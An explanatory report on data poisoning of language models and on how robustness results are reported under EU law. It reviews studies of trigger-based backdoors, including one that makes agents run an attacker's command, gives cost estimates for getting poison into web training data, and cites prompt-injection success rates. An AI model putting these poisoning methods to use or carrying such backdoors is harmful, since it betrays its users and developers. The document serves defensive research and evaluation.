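Larger models withstood altered inputs better mainly when their developers had also trained them against attacks. Size could make a model more or less vulnerable to poisoned training data. A larger model usually trains on more data, which might dilute the poisoned examples, but it also tends to learn more from each example, including the poisoned ones.

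### The old assumption of a fixed percentage

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned language models generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, much as the breakdown point of a median is a share of the records. A 2024 experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text mostly from the web. The experiment tested four attacks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that the attacks that made the model useless, changed its beliefs or made it reveal its prompts still had a measurable effect after later training on clean data. The fourth attack, which made the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist as strongly.

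A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of the training data would need 12 million tokens for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger one. At 1,680 tokens per document, that is about 7,000 and 155,000 documents. If attackers did need a fixed share of the data, large models would be fairly safe because few attackers could place that much text.

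### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models need more poisoned documents by keeping the number fixed while the model and its training set grew together. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

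The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured its success by the rise in perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means the text has visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poison made up a tiny share of the largest training set:

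$$250\times 1{,}680=420{,}000\ \text{tokens},\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model. Their share fell by a factor of almost 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well.

These figures also limit how fast the required number grows with the amount of data. If it lies between 100 and 250 at both ends of the range, it grew by a factor of at most 2.5 while the data grew by a factor of almost 22. That means it scales as the amount of data raised to a power of at most 0.3, whereas the fixed-percentage assumption implies a power of 1.

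In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch, the group of examples it processes before each time it adjusts its parameters. The researchers suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters.

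Clean data may do little to dilute a backdoor because the trigger never appears in it. Every document that contains the trigger still has gibberish after it, no matter how many ordinary documents the developer adds.

The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The model still mostly behaved normally when the trigger was absent or when the prompt contained only something similar. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

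Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into the earlier training data, but the researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause.

The main limit of this work is that both pretraining backdoors were simple. Producing gibberish or switching language takes much less learning than inserting a subtle flaw into a program. The largest model, at 13 billion parameters, was also far smaller than today's leading models. The pretraining experiments stopped before the instruction and safety training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so they don't show whether the backdoors would have reached users.

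### When the harm is a general loss of quality

Some poisoners only want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of harm, with no trigger involved. They compared poisoned and clean models of the same design on ordinary text and found that the loss of quality roughly follows a power law:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

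Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. The exponent a was not a whole number. If a little poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the model started at a smooth minimum of its error, then the error should rise in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds under fairly general smoothness conditions, so the real case must violate at least one of those conditions. They propose that the cause is heavy tails, meaning that rare examples carry a lot of the information.

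Their solvable example is a linear regression in which each record informs only one of the weights. The chance that a clean value exceeds t is t<sup>−q</sup>, so a smaller q means a heavier tail. The developer caps values at τ, as the lender capped income. A higher cap keeps more genuine information but lets each poisoned record do more damage, so the best cap balances the two.

The outcome depends on how much data there is for each weight. When data is scarce, a weight rests on a handful of records, and one poisoned record among them can't be outvoted. It causes an error of about τ² on that weight, and the share of weights affected is proportional to ε. When data is ample, every weight averages many clean records with a few poisoned ones, so the poison shifts each weight by only about ετ. Leaving out constants, the harm in the two cases is

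$$\text{scarce: }\ \tau^{-q}+\varepsilon\tau^{2}\ \rightarrow\ \varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}\qquad\qquad \text{ample: }\ \big(\tau^{-(q-1)}+\varepsilon\tau\big)^{2}\ \rightarrow\ \varepsilon^{2-2/q}$$

where the arrows show the result with the best cap. With q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth then cuts the harm to a tenth when data is scarce and to a hundredth when it is ample. For extremely heavy tails, with q below about 1.24, the order reverses.

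The theory predicts that adding clean data protects against a general loss of quality, but protects least where the model has few examples to learn from. If an attacker places the same number of poisoned documents in a training set 22 times as large, with C unchanged and q = 2, the harm falls by a factor of 22 in the ample case but only by about 4.7 in the scarce one.

The effect of model size is harder to determine from this study. In the language-model runs, C and a both increased with model size when each model trained for a length suited to its size. Higher C means more harm, but higher a means the harm shrinks faster as poison gets rarer, so larger models could be worse off at high poison rates and better off at very low ones. The runs poisoned a larger share of the training data than backdoor studies do. The exact results apply only to the stylised regression, and Halder and colleagues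 acknowledge that the link to language models rests on hypotheses they haven't established.

### Opinions planted through public discussion

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a harm between these two, a preference for one company over its rival. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to make them favour, for example, Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred answer than to the same answer with the names swapped, and compared this rate with that of a clean model of the same size.

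Pretraining on data with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned shifted preferences by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. Instruction training on clean examples then removed most of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it (7.4 of 18.6 points), while the two largest kept under 15%. On its face, this suggests that larger models are safer once training is finished.

Graf and colleagues fixed the poisoned share, so their larger models also saw much more poison. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to estimate the amounts and compare models that saw similar ones:

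| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (calculated) | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

In each pair, the larger model trained on about 11 times as much text, yet a similar amount of poison shifted its preferences about as far. This agrees well with the finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their percentage of the training data. After instruction training, however, the larger model kept much less of the shift.

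One possible reason is that all sizes received the same clean instruction examples, and larger models learn more from each example. The "under 15%" figure also depends on the share of poisoned data. At the lowest share, 0.001%, the largest model kept about 21% of its shift and the smallest about 60%, though these percentages are calculated from differences of a few points.

### When larger models are easier to poison

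The newest experiment suggests the opposite. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, so the amounts of clean and poisoned data were the same at every size. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared in its input. All later training was clean and consisted of instruction training, preference training (which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones) and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

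When the trigger was text that could occur naturally and 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the finished agents ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts at the smallest model size, 52% at the middle size and 93% at the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 2%, 4% and 11%. The agents almost never ran the command without a trigger, and the poisoning did not affect their ordinary abilities.

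The same study shows that 250 documents is not a universal threshold. Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model with only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The finished agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a model trained with the same random seed on 200 times as much poison. The 1.4% figure is imprecise, because it comes from a single training run and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents gave an even lower rate (0.8%). Still, the more complex behaviour clearly took far more poison to plant reliably.

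The number of poisoned examples does not always matter more than their percentage. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues used fine-tuning data to give models a subtle liking for a person or institution. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, both 40%. The effect was stronger in larger models. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) summarises earlier work in which Dillon Bowen and colleagues also found larger models more susceptible to poisoning.

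| Study | Harm | What stayed fixed as models grew | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Number of poisoned documents | About the same |
| Graf and colleagues, after pretraining | Preference for a company | Poisoned share | Steady or stronger |
| Graf and colleagues, after instruction training | Preference for a company | Poisoned share | Mostly weaker |
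| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a trigger | Share and number | Stronger |
| Draganov and colleagues | Liking for a person or institution | Share and number | Stronger |

Whether clean data contradicts the poison could explain most of these results. Clean data never contains a secret trigger, so adding more of it, or following it with clean instruction training, does little to remove the model's response to the trigger. But every clean document helps to correct a general loss of quality. A preference between companies can show up in answers to ordinary questions, which instruction training changes. The liking in the fine-tuning experiment also had to compete with clean examples in the same small dataset, which would explain why the percentage mattered there. None of the studies tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for the slow fading of the language-switching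 backdoor.

### Getting altered data into a training set

An attacker also has to get the documents into the data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could do this cheaply for datasets distributed as web links, by buying expired domains that the links point to. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the Carlini team's estimate that about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. Carlini's team also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens taken from Wikipedia, which Souly and colleagues put at about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset.

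Most web text comes from less prominent sites, so Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on an ordinary web page would end up in training data. They simulated the process on archived pages and posted nothing on real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality:

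$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.13\%$$

To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider it achievable with automated posting, but the estimate doesn't account for sites' defences against such posting. The comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. A page with one poisoned comment may therefore affect a model much less than one of those documents, and the real number of pages needed could be much higher. Online advertisements weren't a workable route because the text that web crawlers save doesn't include them.

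People are already trying to poison models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, January 2026) reports on a project that gives website owners faulty code and text to feed to AI companies' crawlers. The project's stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of its output by hand and found errors in 68% of the documents.

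They then looked for the output of such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. In the crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and most of the rest came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages, mainly to waste their time. One Nepenthes page from 2025 had also reached FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

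This is solid evidence that deliberately altered text reaches real training data, but it doesn't show that the text has damaged a model, because Zhang and colleagues trained no models on the output. Fourteen documents with assorted errors are also far fewer than 250 that all train a model to give the same response, and any general loss of quality from them would probably be too small to measure.

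Other reported cases don't clearly involve training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group whose false story led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved, so this could happen without poisoned training data. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) found no public record, as of August 5, 2026, of an attack in which a hidden implant spread through many AI agents and later made them cause destruction together.

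### How well the defences work

If an attack needs a certain number of poisoned documents in the final training set, a filter that removes a fraction r of poisoned documents multiplies the number an attacker must submit by 1/(1 − r). For an attack that needs 250 documents, a filter that catches 98.4% raises that number to about 15,600, while one that catches 6% raises it only to 266.

In tests on 19 poisoned datasets, *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned images, caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and never less than 90%, while three rival filters averaged between 7% and 47%. TraceGuard also discarded 5.4% of the clean data. Draganov and colleagues found that simple filters caught every example of a crude backdoor but under 6% of the subtle poison the researchers had made themselves, even when the filter was a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked.

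Fine-tuning data seems especially hard to screen. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried several standard methods for spotting unusual text. Most versions of these methods found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned example with no false alarms.

Even a very good filter can miss enough poisoned examples for an attack to work. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands* (2026), a filter that removed 99% of the poison still missed 54 examples, and a few dozen were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate. A developer therefore needs to know how many poisoned examples a filter is likely to miss, as well as the percentage it catches. The certificates from splitting the data are useful because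 they are also stated as a number of altered records, but training many submodels is impractical for a large language model.

The filters developers use to clean web data weren't designed to catch poison. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through a public filtering process, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters checked the form of the code, not whether it worked. Rewriting documents with another model before training is more promising against some attacks. Graf and colleagues found that it removed planted gibberish, but about two-thirds of false claims survived.

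Records of where data came from could stop poison that looks normal, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates, but they tested none of these. Zhang and colleagues' search of Common Crawl gives a rough idea of how well a blocklist might work. Besides 564 documents from addresses disclosed on Reddit, they found 4,353 on two sites that no Reddit post in their data had disclosed, both run by the developer of another crawler trap. A blocklist based on those posts would have caught only about 11% of these documents.

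Clean retraining sometimes removes a backdoor, but developers can't rely on it, especially when the backdoor comes from pretraining. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training disabled a backdoor from an earlier fine-tuning stage in models of three sizes. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on 10,000 mathematical examples lowered an attack's success rate against a reasoning model, but the rate stayed above 50% and the model's useful abilities declined. In the largest agent that Hu and colleagues trained, the attack with the naturally occurring trigger succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after instruction training, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

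For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each action before it runs, restricting what the agent may do, and requiring human approval for risky commands. These controls don't require finding the poisoned data or knowing the trigger. The researchers didn't measure how many attacks the controls would stop.

### What would settle the question for frontier models

The existing experiments mostly change several things at once. To separate them, researchers could find the number of poisoned documents N needed for, say, 50% attack success at many combinations of model size P and amount of clean data D, and fit

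$$\ln N=c+\alpha\ln P+\beta\ln D$$

If clean data dilutes poison, β is positive, and the fixed-percentage assumption is that β = 1. If larger models learn poison more readily, α is negative. Souly and colleagues increased P and D in proportion in their main experiment, so the results show only that α + β is between about −0.3 and 0.3. Their extra runs with half and twice the data suggest that β is small, but those runs covered only the two smaller models and a fourfold range of data.

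Even that rough limit can show whether scale offers real protection, if the same trend continues. Suppose a leading model trains on 20 trillion tokens, about 77 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model, and is larger in the same proportion. The gibberish backdoor would then need about 920 documents instead of 250 if the exponent is 0.3, and about 19,000 if it is 1.

Leading developers could test this without training a series of giant models. A developer could add harmless triggers to the training data of a large model that it is training for research anyway. Each trigger would be linked to a different meaningless response, and the number of documents containing a trigger would range from 50 to 10,000. A single training run would then show how the success rate changes with the number of documents. If the developer tested ten triggers at a given number of documents and all ten worked,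 it could be 95% confident that at least 74% of similar triggers would work in that model at that number, assuming that the triggers don't affect each other.

The test should include every training stage that a real product goes through. Many developers now add a stage after pretraining that gives extra weight to high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how it affects poisoning. Instruction and safety training at leading companies is also probably longer and more varied than in any of these studies. The developer should measure the attack's success before and after each stage, and repeat the experiment with its own data filters on.

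It should also include behaviours of different difficulty, because the 250-document result covers only simple ones. A harmless version of a complex backdoor could make an agent create an empty file when it meets a trigger. If a few hundred documents were enough to install this backdoor in a leading model, attackers could plausibly place that many, and developers would need filters that miss almost nothing. If it took hundreds of thousands, as the experiment with agents suggests it might for some triggers, the difficulty of getting that much text past the filters would be a substantial defence.

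## How robustness results are reported and to whom

Testing a model produces many figures, each valid only for a particular attack, range of inputs or amount of poisoned data. The people who rely on the model will see a few of these figures at most, and the selection can mislead them even if every figure is accurate. For example, the transformer that Niewzwaag and colleagues attacked kept 94% of its accuracy but only 67% of its ability to catch defaulters, and a developer could truthfully publish only the first figure.

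### What each reader has to decide

The lender's executives decide whether to use the model and how much money to risk on it. To make those decisions, they need attack success rates converted into losses. Suppose 10,000 of the lender's 50,000 applicants a year would default. The model normally approves 24% of them, but it approves 29% if they misstate their income and debts. If one in ten of them cheats, the lender makes about 50 extra bad loans a year and, at $10,000 each, loses $500,000. The executives can compare that with the cost of checking payslips. Testing the model can't show how many applicants will cheat, so the executives need to see the loss under several assumptions about that number.

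Loan officers, who decide individual cases, need to know the range of inputs over which the model is reliable, why the system sent them an application, and which errors the input checks miss, such as a monthly income that a well-paid applicant enters as an annual one. According to the FDIC text, the model probably needs revision if officers often override it or if their overrides consistently improve the results. The text also warns that people rarely challenge a result that benefits them. Sales staff who earn commission on each loan, for example, are unlikely to report that the model approves too many.

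Regulators decide whether the evidence supports the lender's claims, so they need enough detail to repeat the tests, including the code, the random seeds and the pass marks the lender set in advance. A refused applicant decides whether to contest the refusal, so they need to know which entries the model used, whether any were wrong, and how to get an officer to look at the case. The model's average performance is of little use for that decision.

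One document can serve different readers only if its terms are clear. The FDIC text notes that decision makers and modellers often have different backgrounds and may interpret the same report differently. For example, a modeller may read "robust to changes of 0.1" as a tenth of a standard deviation on each input, while an executive could easily read it as 10%.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

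SR 11-7, the American guidance in force until April 2026, advised banks to show decision makers a range of estimates for different inputs and assumptions. The loan model's estimate for its typical applicant is 82%. Here is the same applicant under other conditions:

| Scenario | Estimated chance of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 82% | Approve |
| Income 20% lower | 81% | Approve |
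| Debt-to-income ratio of 30% instead of 17% | 75% | Approve, narrowly |
| One missed payment | 67% | Refuse |
| Income 20% lower, ratio of 25% and one missed payment | 60% | Refuse |

An executive can see from this that a moderate fall in income hardly affects the decision, but a single missed payment affects it heavily. The weight of −0.8 on missed payments is an estimate. If it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to −1.0, the 67% becomes a range of 62% to 71%, and the lender still refuses.

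Such ranges can still be too narrow because they assume that the model has the right general form. Comparing several kinds of model helps, but the true value can still fall outside all their estimates. In the earlier example of borrowers with a debt-to-income ratio of 60, the four models gave estimates from 50% to 82%, and the true figure was 35%. The FDIC text advises caution when a model and its benchmark agree, since agreement can falsely reassure a bank.

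If a bank lacked the data to validate a model before using it, the guidance told the bank to report this to users and senior management and to compensate with other controls. The lender has never lent to anyone with an income of $500,000 and three missed payments, so it should report that the model's accuracy for such people is unknown.

### One overall score or a profile

A single score is easy to compare across products and over time, and easy for a busy executive to remember. Rabanser and colleagues calculate one for AI agents for these reasons, but they advise users to look at the individual measures that matter most for their purpose.

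The robustness ratio, which divides an agent's success rate when its tools fail by its normal success rate, can mislead. An agent that completes 30% of its tasks in both conditions has a ratio of 1.0. Another agent that completes 90% normally and 81% when its tools fail has a ratio of only 0.90, although it succeeds almost three times as often under the same faults. Because the ratio measures only how much performance an agent loses relative to its normal level, a report should always give both success rates too.

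Averages have a different problem, which is that they hide rare but severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as

$$S=1-P(\text{violation})\times E(\text{severity}\mid\text{violation})$$

where a violation is a breach of a rule, such as deleting data without permission, and severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts of the overall score, that 1% would lower the total by only 0.0025. The researchers leave safety out of the average and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard limit.

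But the safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99. A bank might tolerate that agent but reject the one that occasionally does something disastrous. Rabanser and colleagues also define separate measures of how often violations happen and how severe they are, and a report should include both.

A profile, which lists each measure separately, avoids these problems but is easier to exploit. A vendor with twelve measures can put only the best three in its brochure. One answer is to fix the measures and pass marks before testing and require the model to pass on every measure. That rule can be too harsh when there are many measures. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests through bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The lender can reduce this risk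 by using larger samples, or by deciding in advance to repeat any narrow failure on new data.

### Whether better scores mean better models

CSET raises a more basic doubt about whether improving a model's scores makes it more dependable at all. It describes work by Stanford researchers who tested image models on recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images. They tried many changes to training and found that almost all improved only one of their five reliability metrics. For instance, adding slightly edited copies of the training images affected performance on slightly unusual images but did not clearly improve the models' stated confidence or their ability to spot unfamiliar images.

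CSET argues that if the metrics don't improve together, improving them may also leave unmeasured qualities unchanged, including real-world performance. It concludes that policymakers should not write a single technical specification or test for reliability.

The study also found that starting from a model already trained on other data improved four of the five metrics at once. It slightly lowered the fifth, accuracy on ordinary images, which matters to a buyer whose inputs are mostly ordinary. Many changes improved one metric without harming the others, so a developer could in principle combine them.

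There is good evidence that one laboratory metric can't substitute for another, at least for image models. It is only an inference that laboratory metrics reveal little about real use, because the study compared the metrics with each other and not with results in the field. A lender can check this inference by recording predictions based on its tests, such as the share of applications that officers will have to review, and comparing them with what happens.

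### What EU law requires providers to declare

The EU's AI Act makes some of this reporting a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses it, so a lender that builds its own model is both.

Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in its instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). Article 13 extends the duty to robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions must state the levels that the provider has tested and deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where appropriate, the input data the system needs. Together, these disclosures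 come close to giving deployers the conditions under which the system works reliably, the evidence for that, and a fallback.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify a unit or format for reporting the level of robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out that the provider also chooses the accuracy metric, and that a model can look more robust under one metric than another. They want standards and official guidelines to tell providers how to choose.

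The Act covers whole systems, while most research tests models alone. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. The loan model alone failed seven of the nine earlier extreme-value tests, and simple input checks would have prevented six of those failures. Results for the whole system describe what applicants will experience, but a deployer also needs results for the model alone to know what will happen if someone switches off the checks.

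The instructions for use go to deployers, so applicants may never see them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it does not entitle them to see the robustness tests.

### How the law separates errors from attacks

Article 15 treats robustness as resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" and cybersecurity as resilience to outsiders who try to alter how a system works. It places data poisoning and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues explain that the difference is whether the cause is deliberate. An income figure that a clerk mistypes is therefore a robustness problem, but it would be a cybersecurity problem if someone had entered the same figure as a lie.

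The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, but measures against attacks need only be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues read the first standard as slightly stricter and suggest this is because providers have more control over errors than over attackers. Neither standard requires perfection, because the Act allows some remaining risk and takes account of the state of the art.

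The Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity fits poisoning badly. The Act mentions organisational measures for robustness but only technical solutions for cybersecurity, yet some of the lender's best protections against poisoning are organisational, such as limiting who may change a label and comparing labels with the payment ledger. It is also unclear whether an employee who relabels loans counts as an unauthorised third party. A lender would be unwise to skip those controls because of either gap.

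Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a weakness is specific to AI by imagining the model replaced with handwritten rules and asking whether the weakness would disappear. By that test, relabelling training records exploits an AI-specific weakness, because handwritten rules don't learn from records. Simply lying about income may not, since the lie could fool handwritten rules just as well.

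The Act also requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, without defining "consistent". Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in accuracy or robustness over time could serve as a measure. Systems that keep learning must also deal with feedback loops, in which a model's outputs affect its later training data. The lender has this problem because it can only find out whether people repay by lending to them. If the model wrongly refuses a group of good borrowers, the next month's records will contain no evidence of the mistake.

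### The deadlines and the missing standards

According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's main duties. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit, must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore launch a model in November 2027 and lawfully use it for years without the declarations required for a model launched a month later.

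A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in areas including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

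DIN, the German standards institute, now lists robustness as Part 5 of the draft standard prEN 18229 and accuracy as Part 4. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, only 16 months before the first deadline. An older DIN page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes transparency. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, also lists Part 2 as transparency, so the title on the older DIN page is probably left over from an earlier plan.

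The cybersecurity standard is further along. National standards bodies have been reviewing a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), since May 2026. It covers testing resistance to poisoning, what testers should assume an attacker knows, acceptance criteria and instructions for use. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, providers may use another if they justify it in their documentation. The draft explicitly offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

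International standards give some guidance on methods. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues describe the first part as a very general overview. A draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, covers statistical methods for assessing robustness. The series doesn't cover other kinds of model, so a lender using logistic regression would have to adapt it. In the United States, a NIST draft from January 2026 covers how to run automated benchmark tests of language models and report the results.

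Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can be specific enough. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of tests that providers could update as methods change. A lending standard, for example, could require every lender to report the share of defaulters caught, which would make it harder to conceal a low share by reporting only overall accuracy.

### Reporting how many attempts an attacker gets

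Some of the most detailed public results on manipulated inputs appear in system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a since-superseded model from November 2025, shows why the number of attempts matters. Indirect prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack described earlier, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred.

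A report that gave only the single-attempt figure would suggest that the model stops about 95% of attacks, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

Readers also can't calculate the other figures from the first. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred about 99%. The actual figure for a hundred attempts was 63.0%, which suggests that some targets were much harder to attack than others, or that later attempts resembled earlier ones. Attacks on the remaining 37% might still succeed within a thousand attempts.

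Besides the number of attempts, readers need to know what the attacker could see and change, whether the attacks adapted to the model's defences, and what counted as a success. Even if the developer reports all of this, its result doesn't transfer directly to a lender that uses the same model to read applicants' letters, because the lender has different documents, tools and checks.

### A sample report for the loan model

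The following report, about one page long, describes the earlier loan model after the lender added input checks and capped the income that counts towards the score at $200,000. The results are invented, except for the highest estimate after three missed payments, which follows from the model's formula.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Loan model version 4, with input checks and referral to loan officers, tested in November 2026 |
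| Failure | Approving a borrower who defaults, or automatically approving any application outside the envelope |
| Envelope | Loans of $1,000–$40,000, incomes of $10,000–$500,000, debt-to-income ratios of 0–60%, complete records |
| Attacker on live applications | Knows the whole model, can overstate income by 20% and understate the debt-to-income ratio by 5 points, and has unlimited attempts |
| Attacker on training data | One outside supplier, who can alter any record it supplies |
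| Not tested | A recession, suppliers acting together, and triggers already hidden in the lender's own records |
| Fallback | An officer decides. If officers can't keep up, applications wait and the system doesn't approve them |
| Expires | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the lender retrains the model, changes a data supplier or format, or changes its lending rules |

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Uncertainty | Outcome |
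|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters caught, unaltered records | None (baseline) | 608 of 800 (76%) | 73–79% | |
| Repaying borrowers approved | None (baseline) | 2,592 of 3,200 (81%) | 80–82% | |
| Defaulters caught after data-entry errors, as a share of baseline | At least 95% | 592 against 608 (97%) | 96–99% | Pass |
| Invalid records referred | No failures | 300 of 300 | Failure rate below 1% | Pass |
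| Ordinary applications referred | At most 2% | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 1.2–1.9% | Pass |
| Highest possible estimate after three missed payments | Below 75% | 63% | Exact | Pass |
| Defaulters approved after misstating their finances | At most 35% | 232 of 800 (29%) | 26–32% | Pass |
| Defaulters approved with a trigger, 20 altered records | At most 35% in every run | 27% on average | 23–34% across five runs | Pass |
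| Defaulters approved with a trigger, 100 altered records | At most 35% in every run | 83% on average | 70–91% across five runs | Fail |

The lender would respond to the failure by accepting at most 20 training records from any one outside supplier. It should keep the failed test in the report, because a later manager who saw only passes might relax the limit.

The percentage ranges are 95% intervals except in the last two rows, which give the lowest and highest of five training runs. Five runs are too few to show how bad an unlucky run could be. The 1% limit for invalid records holds only if the lender drew them at random from the kinds of error it receives.

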